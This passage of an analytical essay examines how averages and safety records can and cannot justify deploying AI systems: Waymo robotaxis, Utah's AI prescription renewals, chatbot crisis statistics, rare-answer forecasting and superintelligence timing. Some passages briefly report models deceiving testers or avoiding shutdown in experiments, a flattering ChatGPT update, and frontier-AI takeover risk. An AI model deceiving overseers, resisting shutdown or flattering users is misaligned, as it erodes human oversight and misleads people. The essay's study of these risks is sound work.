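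Delay can also cause irreversible harm, because approving a system next year won't help anyone who dies waiting for it. Withdrawing the RotaShield vaccine proved hard to undo, since the trials in poor countries stopped and another took years to arrive.

### Imagined disasters

An advocate of deployment could object that this approach lets anyone block anything by imagining a disaster. If L is large enough, G ÷ (G + L) falls below any limit that a company could prove on the probability of disaster. For example, no safety record could prove that hackers won't seize every robotaxi in the country and drive them into crowds. By the same reasoning, nobody should have adopted electronic hospital records or piped water.

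The objection succeeds against minimax, the rule of choosing the action with the least bad worst case, which some cautious people find attractive. Jeffrey thought it far too cautious as a general rule, because using it means treating nature as an intelligent enemy who will always pick whatever hurts people most. He conceded that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but said nobody had explained when. Minimax doesn't reliably favor refusal either. An advocate can imagine a wildfire in which thousands of people who can't drive die because a city banned the cars that would have evacuated them. Without evidence, we have no reason to give one story more weight than the other.

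One reasonable rule is to count a tail risk only if it comes with a mechanism, a rough probability and a test that could rule it out. The physicists in Rudner's example had all three. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. His suggestion was specific enough for his colleagues to calculate whether the burning gas would lose energy faster than it produced it. They found that it would, and the work went ahead.

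A fleet that blocks ambulances after an earthquake also qualifies. The cars would stop in the road while they wait for remote help, and a mild version of this already happened in the San Francisco blackout. Seismologists can estimate how often a serious earthquake will strike a city. The company can simulate a citywide loss of traffic lights and phone service and measure how long the cars block the roads. If the cars clear the roads by themselves within a few minutes, critics should drop the objection. The claim that software this complicated might do anything doesn't qualify, because no test result could count against it.

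The probability estimate can be very rough. If the company puts the 1,000-crash disaster at 0.01% a year and that is 100 times too low, the true figure is 1%, which is still below 4%. An outside critic usually can't supply even a rough number, because only the company has the code and the driving logs. So it is fair to ask the critic to explain how the disaster could happen, and to ask the company to estimate its probability and run the test. If the company could easily run the test and won't, a reviewer has some reason to suspect that the result would be bad.

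The RotaShield case shows that requiring a mechanism can be too strict. Yen and colleagues report that researchers still don't know how intussusception develops in children, so a regulator who insisted on a mechanism would have dismissed a real harm. A few suspicious cases in the trials were reason enough to look further. The FDA's requirement for the next vaccines is a good model for other tail risks. The agency named one harm and one level of risk, and required a trial that could rule that level out. When the vaccines passed, it licensed them without making their manufacturers prove that no smaller risk existed.

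That leaves the dangers nobody has thought of, such as a car that responds to a collision by dragging the person underneath it. No one can design a test for these in advance, but a reviewer can still ask how often similar systems have surprised their builders, and how much harm a surprise could do before someone stopped it. That harm depends largely on how many cars are on the road and on where and in what conditions they drive, all of which a regulator can limit without refusing the system altogether.

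## Medical AI, chatbots and frontier models

Driverless cars are easier to judge than most AI systems because miles are a good measure of their exposure and people usually notice a crash. A patient or chatbot user may never connect an injury with the software that contributed to it. Companies therefore tend to report something easier to count, such as how often an AI system agrees with doctors, but their numbers are harder to interpret.

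### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. The system belongs to Doctronic, which also runs a medical chatbot. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan. A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses. The system checks the prescription against a national database, then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

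Doctronic's proposal to the state, included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cites a study in which the company's AI system produced treatment plans that matched clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. Doctronic also advertised the result in *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians*.

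*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) examined 500 online urgent-care visits from one week in March 2025, most commonly for sinusitis, flu and bronchitis. It did not test prescription renewals. Each patient first chatted with the AI system, which wrote up a diagnosis and a plan. A clinician received those notes and then saw the patient by video. Another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4, compared the AI system's plan with the clinician's and judged them compatible in 496 of the 500 visits.

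Because the clinicians could read the AI system's notes first, their plans were not an independent benchmark. If a clinician followed a mistaken suggestion, the study would have counted it as agreement. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, makes the same criticism of a study of 102,059 virtual visits. Agreement can also be low when the AI system's advice is good. HealthDay's *AI Recommendations More Often Better Quality for Virtual Care Visits* describes a study of a different system, which agreed with doctors in 56.8% of 461 visits. Reviewers rated the system's recommendations optimal 77.1% of the time, compared with 67.1% for the doctors' decisions.

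"Compatible" was also a loose standard. The main diagnoses in the Doctronic study matched in only 81% of visits, and GPT-4 gave the two sets of notes an average clinical similarity score of 6.1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

The remaining 0.8% is four visits. Hayat and colleagues report that none of the four differences, such as the AI system recommending much broader testing than the clinician did, carried an immediate or high risk of harm. The 0.8% is not an error rate, because the AI system may have been right in some of those visits and both sides may have been wrong in some of the other 496. A doctor reviewed the 97 visits where the main diagnoses seemed to differ, and preferred the AI system's notes in 35 and the clinician's in 9. But the doctor could tell which notes were which, and did not review the visits where the two sides agreed.

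### The drugs on the list

The state's list has about 190 drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. These exclusions remove many of the renewals most likely to go wrong, but the original list included two blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban, and the heart drug flecainide.

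Flecainide is one of the two drugs that more than doubled deaths in the CAST trial. Doctors still prescribe it to suitable patients, but it can be dangerous for people with damaged hearts. A safe renewal therefore depends on knowing whether the patient has developed heart disease since the last prescription. The database that Doctronic checks lists the drugs a patient has received but doesn't reliably include diagnoses or test results.

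A problem with one such drug would barely change an average. If one renewal in 200 were for flecainide and the system got every one of them wrong, its overall agreement with doctors would fall by only half a percentage point. Members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards found the danger by reading the list. In May the office proposed removing flecainide and requiring questions about bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, records the removal of one drug.

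The office also considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record. It decided the company should only recommend this, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might lose access to the service. That is a reasonable worry, but according to the same memorandum, missing information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the program treats.

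### What Utah has found so far

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

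If "overly cautious" means that the doctor would have renewed the prescription, the doctors would have approved about 74% of all requests:

0.72 × 91% + 0.28 × 31% = 74%

A program that approved every request without reading it would therefore have agreed with the doctors 74% of the time. Doctronic's system agreed with them about 85% of the time. That is clearly better, but the margin is much smaller than a reader would expect from the 91% or 99% figures.

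Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a higher figure, 97%, for the share of recommended renewals that either the first or a second doctor considered appropriate. The second doctor reviewed the cases where the first had asked for more information, so this step could only raise the figure. A fair test would also send some approved cases to a second doctor, who might object to a few. The state says reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with each other, which is a better comparison. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the state has since started an independent review.

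The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that after about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But a doctor was authorizing every renewal, so this result reflects the AI system and the doctor together. The agreement requires this review for the first 250 patients. Doctors then review the next 1,000 patients' renewals after the pharmacy has received them, and later only 5% to 10% of renewals each month. By the rule of three, even 250 patients without serious harm would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate of serious harm above 1.2%.

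The case for moving faster is that people die because they don't take their medicine. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that this causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. His figures would imply 37,500 deaths a year nationally, or about 400 in Utah, which has around 1% of the country's people. But his 30% includes people who can't afford their drugs, and faster renewals wouldn't lower the price.

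Patients can get renewals through the program while doctors are still checking them, so keeping the doctors costs money and takes some time but does not deprive patients of the service. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had learned of the agreement only after the state made it, asked for the program to be suspended. A suspension would have cut off the service. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out in reply that a doctor was reviewing every refill.

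In October the state added three more programs. One of them involves initial prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The renewal results provide little evidence about that program, because with a renewal a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug.

### Counting errors instead of agreement

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to study whether Penda's AI Consult tool reduces clinicians' errors. The tool reads a clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible errors, but the clinician makes the decisions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and independent physicians rated a sample of the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic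 errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

This is much stronger evidence than agreement, because the benchmark is what clinicians do without the AI system, and the physicians judged whether the care was right. But errors are still a surrogate outcome. The study found no significant difference in how many patients later said they were not feeling better, possibly because most of the errors were harmless or because most of these patients would have recovered anyway.

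The result also comes from a particular version of the tool. Penda had introduced an earlier version in February 2024, audited 100 random cases, and then redesigned the warnings to appear at important moments without wearing clinicians out. A hospital that installed the same model without that work might not get the same benefit.

Utah could run a similar comparison by randomly assigning patients to AI renewals or ordinary care, then counting missed doses and hospital admissions. Suppose 2% of patients in ordinary care went to hospital each year because of a problem with their medicines, and AI renewals reduced that to 1.5%. The state would need about 11,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than 250, but feasible for a program meant to serve a whole state.

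### ChatGPT users in crisis

People sometimes make the opposite mistake with chatbots and treat an alarming number as proof of harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that each week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The 560,000 includes anyone whose messages contained the signs, whatever their reason for using ChatGPT, but Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* describes them as people turning to the chatbot for mental health help.

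These figures measure how common the conditions are among users, not whether ChatGPT caused them. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, and many others have episodes of mania, so a product with 800 million users will have a great many users with these conditions even if it has no effect on anyone's mind. The 560,000 could include people the chatbot made worse, people it persuaded to see a doctor, and people who would have been just as ill without it.

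When a condition is this rare, even a good detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 0.02% of users are in such a state, and the detector catches 90% of them but flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag about 544,000 people, close to OpenAI's estimate, and about 400,000 of them would be false alarms. A detector that missed many cases could instead make the estimate too low.

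To find out whether a chatbot causes harm, researchers need to compare similar people who differ in their use of it. They could randomly offer people a chatbot or another source of support and measure their symptoms over several months. For a product that most people can already use, a company could introduce a new safeguard in some regions before others and compare emergency visits. Comparing heavy users with light users is easier but provides much weaker evidence, since people may talk to a chatbot for hours because they are already unwell.

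Suicide deaths would be hard to study even at this scale. Worldwide, about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, which would mean around 72,000 deaths a year among 800 million people. A product that raised or lowered the rate by only 1% would change that total by 720. Researchers would have to follow about 31 million people for a year to have a good chance of detecting even a 10% change. OpenAI has enough users, but it would need access to death records, and many users would reasonably object.

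OpenAI's headline claim is that its update produced 65% to 80% fewer responses that fall short of its desired behavior. This number compares counts of bad answers from the new model and an older one, so it supports replacing the old model with the new one. It doesn't show whether people are better off using either model than using none. OpenAI also reports results on conversations it chose for their difficulty, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on those tests do not represent ordinary traffic.

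An average over conversations can also hide harm to a subgroup. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes work to keep the company's safeguards reliable in long conversations. Suppose the safeguards fail in 1% of short conversations and 20% of long ones, and 1% of conversations are long. The average failure rate is about 1.2%, but someone in distress who talks all night faces a 20% failure rate.

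Users' approval is a poor guide to this kind of harm. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days. Users in small trials had liked the update, and it had done well on the company's standard tests. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Fewer than one in 1,000 were found to have the potential to seriously distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, but users rated conversations with more of this potential more favorably than others. The study did not follow people to see whether harm occurred.

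### Forecasting rare answers

Before releasing a chatbot, a company can estimate how likely some rare failures are. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so each question has its own probability of producing a particular bad answer, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Even if a small test produces no bad answers, the company can measure these probabilities and see how high the largest ones are.

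The method has four steps:

1. Collect questions of the kind that users will ask.
2. Estimate each question's probability of producing the bad answer, by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful text.
3. Take the questions with the highest probabilities and convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p).
4. Fit a straight line relating these scores to how rare such questions are, and extend it to the number of questions expected after release.

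The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of questions raises the worst question's score by the same amount. In the invented example below, a company has tested 1,000 questions and forecasts the rest.

| Number of questions | Probability of a bad answer to the worst question |
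|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 15 |

The test would probably have produced no bad answers, but the forecast is that at least one of a million users will ask a question that gets a bad answer about 7% of the time.

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against sets of questions up to about 1,000 times as large as those used to make them. For the worst question, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. That is accurate enough to warn a company that a problem is coming, but not to prove that a very small risk is acceptable. ChatGPT also receives billions of messages a day, so a company that tested 1,000 questions would have to extrapolate much further than the study did.

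The forecasts also depend on real users asking the same kinds of questions as the testers. Someone trying to get around the safeguards will keep changing the question until they succeed, and an unusual conversation that lasts for weeks may be unlike anything in the test. Because the method counts bad answers rather than injuries, estimating injuries would require a separate study of what people do with those answers.

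### The largest delay argument

For frontier models, the most capable AI systems at any given time, the delay argument concerns everyone alive. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the firm that published Immerman's essay, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He lists car crashes and pandemics among the causes of death AI could address. His argument works only if AI would kill few people, but the manifesto doesn't estimate how many it might kill.

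The philosopher Nick Bostrom includes that risk in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive will eventually die, and about 170,000 people die every day.

His simplest calculation assumes that people have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, it cures aging and disease, and people then die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries do now, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With p as the probability that it goes badly, building it raises life expectancy when

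(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below about 97%.

That result is about whether to build superintelligence at all. Someone who would accept a 50% risk over never building it should still wait if a year of safety research would reduce the risk to 30%. Bostrom therefore also models the timing. In a simple version of the model, about 0.76% of the world's people die each year, the risk starts at 20%, and everyone who lives to see a successful launch gains equally. The best length of delay depends on how quickly research lowers the risk.

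| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait before launch |
|---|---|
| 3% of what remains | none |
| 10% of what remains | 10 years |
| 20% of what remains | 8 years |
| 50% of what remains | 4 years |

If research hardly helps, a delay achieves little while people die waiting, and if it helps a great deal, a few years are enough. Bostrom's fuller models add differences in quality of life, a lower value for years in the distant future, and extra weight for people who are worse off, which favors launching sooner. In many cases he finds it best to move quickly until the system is nearly ready and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

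The conclusion depends heavily on counting only people who already exist. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom himself argued that if future generations count equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The later paper sets future people aside without withdrawing that argument, so a reader who cares about them can accept every step and still want a long delay.

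The comparison with surgery is also weak because a patient can refuse an operation, while whoever launches a superintelligence takes the risk for everyone, including people who would rather have their 40 years. Some of them might reasonably think the second 700 years of life are worth less than the first. If the value of a life rose only with the square root of its length, the highest acceptable risk in the simple calculation would fall from 97% to 83%.

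Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject Bostrom's odds, arguing in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. If they are right, even the simple calculation favors not building it yet. Another objection is that ordinary medicine and less powerful AI could save many of the people who would otherwise die during a delay, which would make waiting less harmful than Bostrom's models imply.

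### Why the past can't set the limit

The probability of catastrophe is the most important input to these calculations, and it can't be estimated from a safety record. The rule of three applies only if the event could have happened in the cases counted. If AI companies had released 100 models without a catastrophe, the rule would put an upper bound of about 3% on the risk per model, but only for models like those 100. A system that can't take control of anything will have a clean record whatever it would do with more power, so there will be no relevant record for the first system that can.

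A record also can't include an event that leaves nobody to write it down. Suppose a certain technology destroyed half of all civilizations that built it. The survivors' records would show no such disaster, just as they would if the technology were perfectly safe, so the survivors couldn't use those records to tell whether it was safe.

If models deceive their testers or try to avoid being shut down in experiments, those smaller failures are still a reason to expect trouble from stronger models. The experiments provide evidence about how a catastrophe might begin, but people have to judge how far the results apply to a more capable system. That judgment can be well or badly supported, but it is not an average. Also, if the loss is permanent, withdrawing the system after deployment cannot correct it.

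### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced a less extreme version of this problem in April 2026, when it restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Anthropic gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software.

The average use of the model would probably have been harmless or helpful. But suppose a million people had access and one in 100,000 wanted to attack a hospital or a power company. Ten such people would have the model, even though 99.999% of its users were harmless. The decision depended on how much more damage those ten could do with the model than without it.

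The concern had a mechanism that experts could test by measuring whether a model turns a software flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. If other companies stayed on the trend, attackers might have had a comparable model within about seven months, so the restriction could delay them only for a limited time.

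That time was useful because the selected organizations could repair their software before attackers had the same tool. Most users waited about two months for a model of the same class, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

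## Approve, limit or refuse

Anthropic released Mythos Preview to some users, rather than to everyone or nobody. Regulators can often limit deployment in a similar way. A safety number too weak to justify deploying a system everywhere may still justify deploying it on some roads, at some hours or for some patients.

Treating deployment as a single yes-or-no question can lead to a bad decision even if the average is right. Suppose a company wants to run robotaxis on a city's surface streets and freeways. On surface streets, they would prevent 42 serious crashes a year. On freeways, they have an 80% chance of preventing 5 a year and a 20% chance of causing 30, so the expected number prevented there is

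0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 30 = −2

Approving everything would prevent 40 serious crashes on average, and refusing everything because of the freeways would prevent none, so a regulator limited to yes or no should say yes. Approving only the surface streets would prevent 42 on average.

### Waymo on California's freeways

California split a decision this way in November 2026. Waymo had begun offering freeway trips around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix a year earlier. The company described the problems that followed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On April 11, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five more such events happened on April 19. The company restricted its freeway driving until it had improved how its cars respond to closures. Then on May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed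 lane and into active construction. Waymo concluded that its software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. On May 21 it announced that it had suspended freeway rides across the country, according to Reuters' *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes* (2026). By June 29 it had installed new software on every affected car that could drive without a human. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones and made them slow down when they might be in one. Passengers could take freeway rides again from late July.

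On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's cars from all the state's freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department's finding that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo's service on surface streets continued.

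Waymo replied that the recent incidents on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets and planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). To get the ban lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and the other situations they are designed to handle. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) adds that the ban will stay if the department still finds deficiencies.

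The 95% figure doesn't support Waymo's case here because it has never covered freeways. Even a freeway version would count only collisions. The absence of injuries is more relevant, but three entries without a collision are compatible with a collision risk as high as 63% per entry. If the 13 earlier entries were also harmless and we treat all 16 as independent, the risk could still be as high as 17%. A car that hits a road crew at freeway speed could kill several people.

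The DMV's case is also incomplete, because outsiders don't know how many closures Waymo's cars handled correctly. Human drivers also end up in work zones and sometimes kill workers, and without that number outsiders can't tell whether the cars are worse than people at this. They also can't tell whether the June software helped. The number of cars known to have entered a closure fell from 13 to 3, but cars that make the same mistake on the same night probably share a cause, so it is safer to count dates. There were three such dates in about six months of freeway service before the suspension and one in about 14 weeks after service resumed, which is too few to distinguish an improvement from luck.

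The restriction still seems justified. According to the department, the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026), so Waymo had already had a chance to fix the problem. The people in danger were workers on foot, who gained nothing from the service. The department can also lift the ban quickly if the next fix works. In the meantime, some passengers will take slower and possibly riskier routes through city streets, but that loss is modest compared with stopping the whole service, which would have been hard to defend because Waymo's evidence is strongest on surface streets.

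A narrower order might have been better still. If nearly all the closures are at night, for example, Waymo could have kept offering freeway trips during the day.

### Building a staged release

A staged release is deployment in steps, each with limits, monitoring and conditions for continuing or stopping. The limits should match what the evidence leaves uncertain.

| What is uncertain | A limit that would help |
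|---|---|
| Performance on fast roads | Surface streets only, or a maximum speed |
| Performance in snow | No passengers in winter until supervised tests are complete |
| Harm to a particular group | No driving during school runs, or no treatment for patients at higher risk |
| A fault that affects every copy | A cap on fleet size, with updates for a few cars at a time |

California already uses several of these limits. Until November 2025, its permit limited Waymo mainly to the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and the city of Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The state then opened the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. Utah's program for renewing prescriptions is also staged, with doctors checking every renewal at first and only a sample later.

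California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarizes rules the state adopted in April 2026. Before a company can apply to carry the public, it must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then for another 50,000 without one. Each phase is long enough to reveal a common fault but far too short to measure a crash rate. Human drivers on the streets in Waymo's record would average about 0.19 injury crashes over 50,000 miles. Even cars ten times as dangerous would have a 15% chance of finishing a phase without one.

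The new rules also let local emergency officials declare an area off limits. The company then has two minutes to tell its fleet to leave or avoid it. This is a good response to the worry about robotaxis blocking ambulances, provided the cars can still receive the order when the phone network is down.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company that already has approval to get new permission before it adds a type of road, enters a new area, changes its operating hours, raises its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour or makes a few other listed changes. A new software release is not on the list. The August 2025 update that made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses involved no new road, area or speed, so a similar update today could go out without the department's approval.

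A staged release should include a check after each major software change. The company could rerun a fixed set of tests, including every situation that an earlier version got wrong, and then install the update on a small part of the fleet before the rest. It doesn't have to repeat the whole approval process.

The company and the regulator also have to agree on which harms the company must report. California's Department of Motor Vehicles used to require a report whenever a car in testing left autonomous mode. It dropped this requirement because the count included routine and precautionary takeovers and was of little use for judging safety, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Such a count can even be harmful, since a company can lower it by telling test drivers to intervene less.

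California now asks for reports of collisions, system failures, stuck vehicles and hard braking. A car that drives smoothly through a gap in a row of cones might not appear in any of those reports. The police can now send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law, but only if they see it happen. The list of events to report should explicitly include entering a closed work zone, passing a stopped school bus and blocking an ambulance.

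Koopman and Wagner recommend tying such indicators to specific claims in a company's safety case. If the company claims that its cars recognize freeway closures, every entry into one is evidence against that claim, even if the car hits nobody.

### When to pause

A stopping rule fixes in advance how many bad events will pause a release. Suppose a company brings its cars to a city where human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles. The company says its cars have 82% fewer, or 0.72 per million. The city allows a trial of 2 million miles but requires a pause after a fifth injury crash. The table shows how often a pause would happen, assuming crashes are independent.

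| How safe the cars really are | Expected injury crashes | Chance of a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 82% safer than human drivers | 1.4 | 1.6% |
| 50% safer | 4 | 37% |
| No safer | 8 | 90% |
| Twice as dangerous | 16 | over 99.9% |

If the company's claim is true, the rule will pause only about one trial in 60. The city can check the count every day without making a false alarm more likely, because the number of crashes can only rise and the rule pauses the trial only if the total would have reached five anyway. Repeated checks do make false alarms more likely in a clinical trial, where a result can look significant one month and not the next.

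The city can apply the same method to serious crashes. If human drivers have one every 5 million miles, it could require a pause at the second serious crash within 20 million miles. Cars with 95% fewer serious crashes would trigger the pause about 1.8% of the time, and cars no safer than human drivers would trigger it 91% of the time. But a new service could take years to drive 20 million miles, so the city would need the injury rule as well.

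A pause allows time to investigate and shouldn't be treated as a verdict. Cars that are 50% safer than human drivers would prevent many injuries, yet they have a 37% chance of being paused. If the investigation finds that they are still clearly safer than human drivers, the city can let the trial continue.

If a company applies the injury rule after every update, it has about a 15% chance of at least one unnecessary pause over ten good updates. But each pause does little harm. Suppose an update goes to a tenth of Waymo's fleet, those cars drive 400,000 miles a week, and a false alarm takes them off the road for two weeks. Human drivers covering the same distance would have about 2.6 more injury crashes. With a 1.6% chance of a false alarm, that averages about 0.04 extra crashes per update. The company could reduce this further by returning the cars to the previous software instead of taking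 them off the road.

Starting with a tenth of the fleet gives people more time to react to ordinary crashes, though it doesn't reduce the number of injury crashes before the rule takes effect, which is five regardless of fleet size. If reports arrive a week late and the update has made the cars twice as dangerous as human drivers, a full fleet driving 4 million miles that week would have another 32 injury crashes, while a tenth of the fleet would have about 3. A small fleet also limits the damage if one fault affects all its cars on the same night.

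The calculations above don't work for such shared faults, because they assume independent crashes. The three cars that entered the closure on November 5 could count as three events or as one, so the rule has to specify which. A sensible rule would count them as one when estimating a rate, but also require an immediate review whenever several cars make the same dangerous mistake.

The limit can be a single event when that event should almost never happen. If Waymo and the DMV had agreed in July that one entry into an active closure would suspend driverless freeway trips, the suspension would have begun on November 5, six days earlier than it did. The Waymo that encountered the Highway Patrol on November 6 would not have been on the freeway without a specialist. The department's rule on immediate restrictions doesn't specify how many incidents amount to an imminent hazard. Agreeing on a number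 beforehand makes it harder for a company to explain away each incident and for officials to overreact to an alarming video.

The conditions for resuming should be equally specific. By the rule of three, if Waymo's cars met 300 closures and entered none, that would show with 95% confidence that they enter fewer than 1% of them. This may not be good enough, because a fleet that met 1,000 closures a week at a 1% failure rate would enter ten a week. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 closures without an entry, which the cars could handle with specialists on board to take over.

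### What approvers ask for

Whether an average could be enough for approval also depends on the approver's standard. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German government proposed licensing automated driving only if it promises to reduce harm compared with human driving, a standard known as a positive risk balance. Koopman and Wagner note that people usually measure this balance in deaths, but they recommend looking at injuries too, using a benchmark from comparable roads, and checking whether the cars shift risk onto pedestrians and other vulnerable people.

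In its simplest form, a positive risk balance is the only standard that an average alone could meet. Waymo meets this standard for injuries on the streets its record covers. It does not yet do so for deaths, at the usual 95% confidence level, or for freeways.

The United Kingdom sets a higher standard than the average driver. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for automated cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall because of these cars. If careful drivers had half as many serious crashes as average drivers, they would have had about 29 over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo had 3, or 90% fewer.

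Such an average would be strong evidence of competence, but it wouldn't settle the question. British law already judges particular acts of driving against the standard of a competent and careful driver. Someone with a spotless record who drives into a closed work zone can still be guilty of careless driving. If regulators read the standard for automated cars in the same way, a car could outperform careful drivers on average and still fail because of one behavior.

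California's standard is the absence of unreasonable risk. The company must submit a description of its safety case, covering part failures, safety when everything works as designed, risks particular to AI, cybersecurity, and daily operations. The freeway closures belong in the second category, because nothing on the cars had to break for them to drive between the cones. No average could meet this standard, because the company must explain how it deals with each kind of danger, including those that have never caused a crash.

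| Standard | What the system must do | Could an average be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Cause less harm than human driving | Yes, with the right benchmark and enough data |
| Careful and competent driver | Be at least as safe as a good human driver | Only if nobody judges individual behaviors |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Keep every kind of danger acceptably low | No |

A safety case has weaknesses too. Approvers must decide for themselves how much risk is "unreasonable", and two approvers with the same evidence could disagree. The department also acknowledges that no single overarching safety standard exists for these systems. It asks companies to describe how their evidence supports the case but doesn't require them to submit all of it, because it may be long and highly technical. Reviewers may therefore miss a gap that the company also missed. Waymo prepares a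 safety case before each release, but its cars still drove into work zones. A crash record is a useful check on a safety case because it doesn't depend on anyone having anticipated the danger.

The researcher Bryan Reimer suggests a stricter safety standard as the fleet grows. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes him as saying that expansion requires cars that are "magnitudes safer" than people. If that means ten times safer, Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes would meet the standard, but its 82% reduction in injury crashes would not. However, a stricter standard for average safety would not have kept Waymo's cars out of construction zones, and it could keep a system that prevents most injuries off streets where it is already known to work. Reimer's other point, that the software keeps changing, is a better reason for caution, and a check after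 each update addresses it directly.

### Whether anyone would notice

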